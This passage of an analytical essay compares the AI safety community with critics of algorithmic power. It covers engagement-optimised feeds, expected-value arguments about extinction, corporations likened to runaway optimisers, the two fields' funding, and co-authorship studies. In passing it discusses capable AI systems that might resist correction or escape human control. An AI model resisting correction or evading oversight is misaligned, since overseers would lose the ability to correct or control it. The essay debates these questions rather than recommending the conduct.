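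The best evidence for the critical reading comes from Facebook. As Narayanan recounts, the company surveyed its users in early 2021 and trained models to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". The first model suppressed objectionable posts, but people then opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. The difficulty of specifying good objectives does not explain this decision, because Facebook had a better proxy and chose to weaken it.

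The critic would also ask who owns the data. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos. In Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, such records are the company's raw material. Nextgov's *Senate Hearing Tackles Harms Caused by Social Media Algorithms* (2021) quotes Jessica González of the advocacy group Free Press Action, who told senators that platforms use the data to target people according to their "perceived interests and vulnerabilities", with little accountability.

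A feed also does social sorting, since it groups people with others who behave like them. It can infer something like race from viewing habits, even if the company never asks users their race. Some Black Netflix users, for example, complained that the service advertised films to them with pictures of minor Black characters.

A feed can harm people who don't use it. Suppose post B is a lie about immigrants, and the people who click on it enjoy it and never regret it. The gap the safety researcher describes, between clicks and users' values, is then gone, but the lie still harms the immigrants. The company's own experiments would probably miss this harm too, because they compare users who get a change with users who don't, and damage to a whole society affects both groups.

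Now suppose the company gives in and ranks posts by what users say they value, so that the feed shows A. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a version of this that lets people set weights on the values they want to see. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. This would help many users, though Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences may show people more of what they already agree with.

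But it leaves the company's power intact. The company still holds the records, decides whether to offer the controls, and can weaken them if people open the app less. The participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, also had views on what other people should see, which no personal setting can satisfy. Haven therefore asks whose values a system should align with. She wants Congress to require testing and public participation, and to protect people's option not to use a system at all.

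The critical reading can make companies seem to have more control than they do. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts from friends and family, and counted a reshare as 30 likes. It later found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept a high weight on comments, which probably rewarded posts that start arguments. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over such effects. A public broadcaster that ranked its posts by clicks would also show post B.

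### The two readings side by side

| | AI safety | Critics of algorithmic power |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Clicks stand in for what users value, and better optimisation widens the gap | A company chose clicks because they bring in revenue, and nobody outside could stop it |
| Victim | Users now, and possibly everyone once systems are more capable | The people whom the feed sorts and targets, including some who never use it |
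| Evidence | Theory, simulations and audits of feeds | Company documents, audits and the accounts of people affected |
| Time horizon | Today's feed is a warning about later systems | Today's harm is reason enough to act |
| Remedy | Better objectives, and machines that stay uncertain about what people want | Disclosure, public participation, legal limits and the right to refuse a system |

The remedies overlap more than the table suggests. Russell asked the Senate to pass a law giving researchers access to the platforms. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for effective altruists, lists media pressure and regulation alongside better machine learning. The time horizons are harder to reconcile, because people who want to use limited money and attention well have to compare the harm a feed does now with a small chance of something far worse.

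### Eight million expected deaths

Effective altruists often make this comparison by expected value, which means multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Russell traces the idea to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld. About 8 billion people are alive. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will kill them all, then

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths.

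A 0.1 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Nobody dies in 999 cases out of 1,000, but multiplying the probability by the deaths gives the risk the same weight as a disaster that is certain to kill eight million people, which makes most other problems with AI look small. Cutting the risk from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. Longtermists also count the people who would never be born. If there could be trillions of them, even a far smaller probability outweighs almost any present harm.

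The critics' first objection is that the 0.1 per cent is made up. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argues that expected value works best with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips. Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive come from asking experts about something that has never happened. The result also depends heavily on the guess. At 0.001 per cent, the eight million expected deaths become 80,000, and at 1 per cent they become 80 million.

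One reply is that people have to act on such guesses anyway. Leonard Savage published a theory of expected utility for subjective probabilities in 1954. A government that declines to name a probability still sets a budget, and if it budgets nothing, it treats the risk as negligible. Russell avoids naming a probability and says it is far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late. That is a good argument for some preparation, but not for any particular amount, which the calculation was meant to determine.

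Haven goes further and calls hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She contrasts them with nuclear weapons, whose effects politicians had seen. The contrast is weaker than it looks, since nobody alive could have seen human extinction. Parts of the case for catastrophe are also falsifiable, such as the claim that capable systems will resist correction. Haven herself praises researchers who tested whether AI could devise new poisons, and says they learned something about how a model might threaten human existence.

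The calculation also leaves out who suffers and who is responsible. Suppose a company's software wrongly cuts off benefits to 10,000 people. This counts for almost nothing next to eight million expected deaths, even though the company could fix the error tomorrow. Loi and colleagues object that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a basic right, and that the calculation omits dignity and justice because nobody knows how to quantify them.

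Effective altruists could give extra weight to harms that fall on the worst off, or point out that extinction would kill those 10,000 people as well. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a right is supposed to limit what people may do to improve the total. A better reply is that people also have rights against being put at risk. If the 0.1 per cent figure is correct, AI companies are exposing every person alive to a one in a thousand chance of death without asking them. Someone who cares about unaccountable power can object to that without multiplying probabilities by numbers of deaths.

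Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations may erode democracy, and that a society without working institutions may be unable to cooperate against existential threats. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it because its causes are harder to model. They admit that they would need empirical research to show this bias. If they are right, longtermists should include this risk in their calculation, though they would have to invent a probability for it too.

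They also say that longtermism's calculations are bound to override every present concern. This is fair when the sum includes trillions of future people, because then almost any probability of harm to them outweighs present concerns. But that conclusion doesn't follow from the eight million. The size of a risk is a poor guide to how much another million pounds would reduce it, and if nobody knows how to spend the money on controlling AI, regulating feeds may do more good. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention. Russell says he does not want to imply that anyone should neglect the harms of existing systems.

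### Corporations as runaway machines

Some critics think corporations are already the machine that nobody can control. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) begins his BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and might destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such an AI could solve problems no human could without ever considering whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are capable of this kind of reflection, which he calls insight, but the market does not reward them for using it.

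One of Chiang's examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He also compares the AI with no off switch to technology companies on an almost unregulated internet. He concludes that people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence as "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what they know.

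The comparison fits the feed well, since the company kept pursuing a metric after its own staff had found that doing so caused harm. Some safety researchers also accept the comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compared uncontrollable AI to fossil fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* reports that Russell thought it silly to blame corporations, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". A critic would reply that corporations lobby over those rules and most people never had a say in them.

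In the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander agrees that corporations and superintelligent machines would both be non-human optimisers, but denies that this makes the machines any less likely. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he writes, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. He also points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about superintelligent AI before the billionaires did, so the worry can't simply be a projection of how billionaires behave.

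Alexander is right about the logic, although several of his readers thought he had missed the point of Chiang's essay, which was mainly about capitalism. Chiang's one argument about AI itself is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could equally describe a benevolent genie or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems. One reader replied that even the mathematician would want to use people's atoms to build more brain, which is another example of instrumental convergence.

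Chiang's comparison also works against his own view of AI. He expects a superintelligent machine to realize that nobody is better off with a planet of strawberries. But Alexander observes that everyone at Facebook knows offline friendships matter, and the company still has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If understanding does not restrain a company full of people, there is little reason to rely on it to restrain a machine.

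The comparison with corporations is limited because corporations depend on people. They need customers, which gives them a financial reason to keep people alive. They also need staff, who can refuse orders or talk to the press. Outsiders know how Facebook weighted comments and reshares largely because an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents. Courts can fine a company or break it up, and regulators have some chance of catching up with it because it makes decisions at roughly human speed. A machine that did all its own work and improved its own design would have none of these weaknesses, so evidence about badly behaved companies can't settle whether people could control it.

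These differences may shrink. In 2023, Russell expected fully automated online companies to appear soon in fields such as trading and lending. Such a company would still need customers, but it would act faster than any regulator and have no employees who could expose its conduct, as Haugen did at Facebook.

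## Who paid for each community, and did money keep them apart?

Both communities take money from people who got rich in the industry they warn about. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, has paid for some of the critics' research, and a philanthropic organisation of his handled Frances Haugen's press relations in Europe after she left Facebook with its internal documents. AI safety relies even more on technology fortunes, above all that of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Both communities have had to answer the charge that they serve their donors.

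### Salaries, arts budgets and Microsoft

The critics' work cost little at first. Nettime relied on volunteers and arts budgets. Most surveillance scholars drew a university salary, so they did not have to persuade a donor that their subject mattered. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council helped support *Surveillance & Society*, and in 2008 it gave David Lyon's group 2.5 million Canadian dollars for a seven-year project, a large grant for the field.

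Technology companies began funding critics of algorithmic power in the 2010s. Microsoft employed danah boyd and Kate Crawford as researchers, and a gift from the company helped boyd start Data & Society. In January 2017 Omidyar's foundation, the Knight Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others created the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, with centres at Harvard and MIT as its main partners. Hoffman had been among the first donors to OpenAI just over a year earlier, so he was funding work on both communities' concerns. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) each promised $10 million for research on fairness in AI.

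The Ford and MacArthur foundations, whose endowments came from cars and insurance, offered the critics money with fewer ties to the tech industry. Timnit Gebru needed such money after she left Google in December 2020, following a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. A year later she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations.

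### From Thiel to FTX

AI safety had no universities to support it, so it needed donors from the start. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the Singularity Institute began with a small group of donors, led by the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and he became that company's first investor. Thiel was therefore funding both people who feared AGI and people who meant to build it. He had also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies, so a surveillance scholar who looked up the institute's backers would have recognized his name and had reason to be wary.

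Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, became another early donor, and in 2012 he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. One grant went to Peter Asaro, the philosopher who later complained that Google's ethics board ignored personal data, so the money reached at least one critic. In December, Musk, Thiel, Hoffman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI.

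Campos and Schiff think the new donors changed the field's beliefs as well as its size. The people around MIRI thought alignment was extremely hard and that AI would improve very suddenly. After 2015, influence moved to effective altruists such as Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who expected more gradual progress and thought working inside AI companies could help. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gives away the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had put $330 million into reducing extreme risks from AI.

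Small sums could matter a great deal in such a young field. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, describes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) a 2019 grant of $250,000 to some Stanford students who thought somebody should run a summer programme on AI safety. This became MATS, which began with five fellows and now trains several cohorts of around a hundred people each year. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security.

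The most disputed grant was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Some safety researchers think the money sped up the technology they feared. Others reply, as Campos and Schiff report, that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in the company's decisions. Both could be true, since a company may sell influence cheaply even to a donor it doesn't need. But the influence did not last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within a week.

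For most of 2022, Open Philanthropy seemed likely to have a rival in Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which opened that February and had committed well over $100 million to various causes by the autumn. Its staff resigned together in November, when his exchange, FTX, collapsed. Some people had given up jobs to start safety organisations with the fund's support, and groups that had already received money had to consider whether to return it to the bankruptcy estate. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay the customers whose deposits Bankman-Fried had stolen.

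### How much does each side get now?

The two figures people are most likely to compare come from Coefficient Giving and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations formed in October 2025.

| | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $409 million | about $1 billion | $500 million |
| Period | one year | one year | five years |
| Source | mostly one couple | mostly one couple | ten foundations |
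| Subject | AI and some other catastrophic risks | all catastrophic risks | AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security |
| Status | published grants | planned spending | pledge |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of Coefficient's figure for 2025 and a tenth of its figure for 2026, though neither ratio means much.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) calculated the $409 million by adding up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds. One, for "navigating transformative AI", gave $324.3 million, and the other, which covers global catastrophic risks more generally, gave $85 million. The second total was $97 million until Coefficient revised its list of grants this autumn, and the list also leaves some grants out. The $1 billion for 2026 is an even rougher guide to AI safety funding, because it covers every catastrophic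 risk the funder works on, including engineered pandemics. In March, Coefficient warned that its spending on AI might not rise dramatically this year, although its grants for technical safety research had grown from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Humanity AI's figure is even harder to interpret. The MacArthur Foundation explains that the ten members will pay for some grants from a common fund and make others, called "aligned" grants, from their own budgets. An outsider can't easily tell which aligned grants a foundation would have made anyway. Much of the money will also go to organisations that aren't critics of algorithmic power. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the coalition's notice of May 2026, lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, but also for the Council on Foreign Relations and Student Defense, which will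 write guidance for universities. Data & Society leads a $3 million programme that will start with public meetings in libraries. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects.

Comparing single organisations is more useful. The MacArthur Foundation separately gave AI Now $2 million for work on national security and Data & Society $500,000. With the May grants, that makes $6.5 million for the three best-known critical institutes, even if we count the whole library programme. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, received $36 million from Coefficient in a single grant, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The institutes have other donors, and these figures exclude both the critics' university salaries and the wages of safety researchers at AI companies.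 Safety grant-makers clearly have much more to spend than the critics' institutes, but nobody has the data to say how many times more.

The money for safety is also more concentrated. Manifund's 2025 figures for individual funders add up to about $566 million, though some money is counted twice, and Coefficient accounts for 72 per cent of the total. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. It has organised about $216 million in gifts since 2019, and Moskovitz paid for nearly half of its main round this year. A safety group that loses Coefficient's support has fewer alternatives than a critical institute that loses Ford's, which might still get money from nine other members of Humanity AI.

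### Company money and the critics

Rodrigo Ochigame, a sharp critic of company-funded AI ethics, had worked on it himself, in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, one of the two centres behind the 2017 fund. In "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'", published in *The Intercept* in December 2019, he argued that technology companies promoted talk of ethics to avoid legal limits on what they could sell. In his view, voluntary principles would make the companies look restrained without restricting their business much.

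In "The Grey Hoodie Project", presented at the AIES conference in 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco companies that once paid for health research. They looked up AI researchers on the computer science faculties of four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings, since the total would include a professor who once had a small company grant and then published a damning audit.

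"Gender Shades" exposed errors in a Microsoft product while Gebru was working for Microsoft, which shows that company-funded researchers could criticize their own funder. Her later experience at Google suggests the opposite, and the difference may lie in what each paper threatened. Microsoft could fix a face classifier in a few months. Her Google paper questioned whether companies should build ever larger language models at all, and Google's plans depended on them. If that is right, company money will do the least damage to research on errors the company can correct, which is the kind of research that brought computer scientists into the field. It will do more damage to research on whether a product should exist, the question Joseph Weizenbaum would have put first.

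Humanity AI is partly an answer to this problem. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes its aim as reducing the influence of AI developers. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, one member says it is backing organisations that are "actively shifting the balance of power". But Omidyar's fortune came from eBay, Packard's came from Hewlett-Packard, and Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's browser. These ties are looser than a company grant, but still relevant.

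AI companies now also give directly to the kinds of groups that critics want to empower. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local charities, arts groups and newsrooms, nearly three times the amount Humanity AI announced in May. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI or none. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a local newspaper that has received about $300,000 from it may hesitate to criticise the company's next data centre.

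### Washington, and the ties to Anthropic

AI safety funding attracted much less scrutiny until it reached politics. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. People who spoke to Politico feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers' attention on remote catastrophes and steer them towards licensing rules that suited OpenAI and Anthropic.

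Congress has few technical staff of its own, and outside bodies have sent it scientists for decades. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows there. Open Philanthropy's arrangement looks fairly mild by comparison, since a foundation has no products to protect. But the objection to it has more force because Moskovitz, one of the foundation's donors, was an early investor in Anthropic, a company that the new rules would affect.

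When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and also advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Transformer also reports that Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Its reporter found that people mostly handle such conflicts in good faith, but that the appearance of a conflict remains.

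One reason for these ties is that the field started without credentials. Campos and Schiff explain that early funders could not judge applicants by degrees, university programmes or records of success. They had to rely on other signs, and in practice it helped to know the applicant. A research council would have asked for publications and outside referees, but federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research.

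The ties may also influence what researchers study. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability reflected "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks favours other methods, so this is a rival's view. Safety donors also increasingly pay for the journalism that might investigate such influence, including Transformer's. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the safety movement plans to fund more.

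Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that the organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Its donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit last year so that they would not profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They have not disclosed which non-profit holds the shares.

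In October 2026 Coefficient Giving added a general rule for its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies. It will immediately donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, and keep no financial interest in the companies. Manifund relays an estimate that this could involve hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The Against Malaria Foundation welcomed the gift in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

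The rule is a good one and deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. Suppose Coefficient invests $20 million in a start-up that tests AI models, then funds a think tank that wants Congress to make such tests compulsory. If Congress agrees, the start-up's shares may rise tenfold. Under the rule, the gain would go to bed nets, and Coefficient's AI budget would stay the same. But the rule doesn't cover the shares that future donors own, which now matter far more.

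Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which AsiaOne puts at $112 billion. Many of the company's 5,300 employees also plan to give, and Anthropic matches their gifts of shares, although most of them cannot sell or donate the bulk of their holdings until next spring. The interest in charity goes back a long way. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls discussing with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, which causes could do the most good. (He told the story at an event of the Hertz Foundation, which had also paid Phil Agre's stipend at MIT.)

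Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. One founder will give to a savings scheme for American children, according to the US treasury secretary. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, and it hopes to advise many new donors, but it spends heavily on other causes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces funding that brings Coefficient's promises for global health to $4.5 billion over three years. At its present rate, Coefficient is likely to spend less than that on AI over the same period.

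Still, even a twentieth of the founders' pledge would be $5.6 billion, almost fourteen times what Coefficient's two funds gave in 2025. That sum would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, and so would the budgets of the groups that are supposed to scrutinise Anthropic. The Next Web makes the same point about founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets. A donor who has already sold their shares has less at stake. A safety group could also refuse the money. The Astralis Foundation takes nothing from major AI companies or their staff, and Manifund reports that it still expects to raise about $100 million this year.

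### What money can explain

These donors cannot have caused the original separation. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron were mocking the Extropians in 1995, when both sides had little money. By the time Musk made his gift, the safety community had its own forums, vocabulary and favourite books, and surveillance studies had had a journal for more than a decade. Large grants can at most have preserved or widened the distance.

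Money probably did keep the two communities apart, first by making contact unnecessary. A field with little money has to rely on other fields' conferences, students and reviewers, so it has to explain itself to them. Open Philanthropy's money let safety researchers train their own recruits and pay them to work outside universities. The student Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues imagined could reach a salaried post without meeting anyone who had read Oscar Gandy.

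The donors' rules for choosing grants also keep the two sides apart. Effective altruists look for neglected problems, where an extra dollar should do more good because few others are paying. When Smith asked Berger why Coefficient did not spend more on American democracy, Berger answered that the subject was less neglected than others. By the same reasoning, an effective altruist would leave discrimination and civil rights to Ford and MacArthur. This is sensible up to a point, but it makes each side's work a reason for the other side's donors to stay away. The argument that AI safety is neglected is also weaker than it was in 2015, because the field now has a billion-dollar funder and a dozen smaller ones.

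A researcher might suspect that a model for screening benefit claims conceals the real reasons for its decisions, and might want claimants to help design the tests. Concealment is a standard worry in AI safety, and critics of algorithmic power have long demanded that people judged by a system help to evaluate it. Coefficient's current call for new safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund. Humanity AI's open call is for community-led projects in education, work or culture. The researcher might get money from either funder by playing down half of the project.

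Some funders support goals that both communities share. Manifund lists liability laws and labelling requirements among Tallinn's priorities, and many critics want these too. A new German fund, to which the investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million, pays for work on both loss of control and the concentration of power. Funding does not have to divide the two communities, but a donor with a single cause will usually divide them unintentionally.

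The collapse of FTX offers some evidence about whether the two communities would have been closer without large grants. The AI safety community lost one of its largest sources of money within a week, but this did not push its researchers towards the critics. The following year brought the open letters and the worst quarrels so far. The evidence is weak because Open Philanthropy kept funding safety work, and because ChatGPT was released in the same month as the collapse and gave everyone more to argue about.

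Hoffman funded both communities in the 2010s, and the NSF later did too. It had run its fairness programme with Amazon, and in 2023 it opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, half of it funded by Open Philanthropy and its donors. But the NSF supported the two kinds of research through separate programmes with separate private partners. Sharing a funder evidently does not bring fields together if each grant covers only one kind of work.

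Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the opening valuation, into a fund that it will own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might address, and bars it from using the shares for lobbying or political giving. The shares are worth 150 times Humanity AI's five-year pledge. If even a small part goes to research on work, an AI company will become one of the largest funders of a subject that critics have studied since Norbert Wiener wrote to the auto workers' union. Critics who accept the money will then face the same questions about independence that they have been asking safety researchers.

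## How separate are they when measured?

If money made contact unnecessary, members of the two communities should seldom write papers together or discuss each other's work. Three pairs of researchers have tried to check this by sorting thousands of papers into ethics and safety. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the papers' subjects and looked for papers that discuss the other side. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, in *Whose Safety?*, measured how fast each kind of research has grown and which harms it mentions.

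### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their best-known figure is a homophily of 83.1 per cent, which is the share of co-author links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem work on safety, and Dora, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Everyone has written with both of the others in their group, which makes three links per group, and Cem has also written with Dora. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86 per cent.

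A figure like this means little until we compare it with chance. If three safety researchers and three ethicists paired up at random, we would expect 40 per cent of the pairs to fall within a group, because six of the 15 possible pairs do. With nine safety researchers and one ethicist, we would expect 80 per cent, because 36 of the 45 possible pairs join two safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller studied roughly similar numbers of papers from each side, so chance should give something closer to half, and 83.1 per cent is well above that.

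Deciding who belongs to which side is harder. Roytburg and Miller had to infer this from people's papers, and they classed 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers as mixed. To see why the treatment of mixed authors matters, suppose Cem and Dora never wrote together, but a seventh researcher, Gus, wrote one safety paper with Cem and one ethics paper with Dora.

| Treatment of Gus | Links counted | Links within a group | Homophily |
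|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him out | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Assign him to safety | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Assign him to neither side | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The 83.1 per cent homophily in the real network can't come from counting every link of a mixed author as a link across the divide. If mixed authors make up half the network and have at least as many co-authors as other people, they take part in at least half of the links, so homophily would be at most 50 per cent. Leaving mixed authors out wouldn't give 83.1 per cent either, if everyone else has published on only one side. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have a joint paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, so every remaining link would be within one side and homophily would be 100 per cent.

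The calculation therefore seems either to assign mixed authors to a side or to treat them as a third group whose links with one another count as internal. Either way, at least a third of all links count as staying within a group even though they involve at least one mixed author.

Researchers do specialise. If a coin toss had decided each paper's label, half of the authors with two papers and three quarters of those with three would have published under both labels. But half of the regular authors have published under both, so the two populations appear to overlap.

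Roytburg and Miller also report that about 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two sides, and conclude that contact depends on a handful of people. Their detailed figures, which are for authors rather than papers, show that the best-connected 5 per cent control 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, and the top 1 per cent control 58 per cent.

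Most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the two labels at random, the top 5 per cent of authors still controlled 86.4 per cent of the chains, and the top 1 per cent controlled 52.9 per cent. Co-author networks tend to depend on a few prolific people. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post, finds the same inside AI safety, where a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the rest. The hubs in Roytburg and Miller's network do seem to collaborate across the divide more than other authors, since homophily rises to 90.7 per cent without them.

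They also counted how many pairs of authors can be connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Such chains connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5 per cent they would expect if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6 per cent for two safety authors but only 15 per cent for two ethics authors, so an ethicist is slightly more likely to have a short chain to a safety researcher than to another ethicist. Part of the apparent distance between ethics and safety may therefore reflect how loosely ethics authors are connected to each other. With chains of up to seven links, the gap between mixed pairs and pairs from the same side is no longer statistically significant.

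### Which papers are about safety?

All these figures depend on how the papers were sorted. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched a list of keywords. Some keywords were poor guides, because the safety list included "testing" and "validation", which could turn up in almost any paper on machine learning, and "transparency" could appear in papers from either field. They tested the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The lists caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics.

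A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then screened the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matching papers and excluded almost half. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This is good evidence that the model applied Roytburg and Miller's definitions as they intended, but it doesn't show that anyone else would choose the same definitions.

Silva and Oduro defined safety differently, counting a paper only if it dealt with highly capable systems and their misalignment, misuse or escape from control. They used language models for all of the classification, because a word such as "alignment" can refer to a machine's goals or to lining up two medical images. When they looked up 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own data, they agreed on 81 per cent of the ethics papers but only 27 per cent of the safety papers. They had put most of the other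 safety papers under reliability or general machine learning, and about a tenth under ethics.

Neither definition is wrong, and the broad one is in the spirit of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But the choice of definition affects what the 83.1 per cent measures. The figure mostly describes how often people who study fairness write papers with people who make software more reliable. It provides almost no evidence about researchers who worry about losing control of AI, who could be more or less isolated than it suggests.

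Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead sorted papers by where they came from, which avoids keywords but produces other odd classifications. For example, every AIES paper counts as ethics, even the one by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on an AI arms race. Their safety papers include "Consistency Models" (2023), in which OpenAI researchers describe a faster way to generate images. Their tables list it as an example of the risk of malicious deepfakes.

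Silva and Oduro did the most to test their own labels. They ran a second model, from a different company, on a sample of the papers. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on which papers to keep for closer reading, and 85 per cent on whether ethics or safety was central to a paper. Most papers met this second criterion, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them. Nobody checked for papers that both models had misread in the same way.

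### What the papers are about

Under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, there was very little safety research until recently. They classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. In 2020, 34 papers were about safety, or 0.5 per cent of that year's total. By 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4 per cent, and safety had overtaken ethics, which stayed between 5 and 7 per cent over the whole period. The number of safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580.

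Ethics researchers mostly publish where safety researchers do. About two thirds of ethics papers and 97 per cent of safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. But the three ethics conferences in the study accepted only 63 safety papers over six years.

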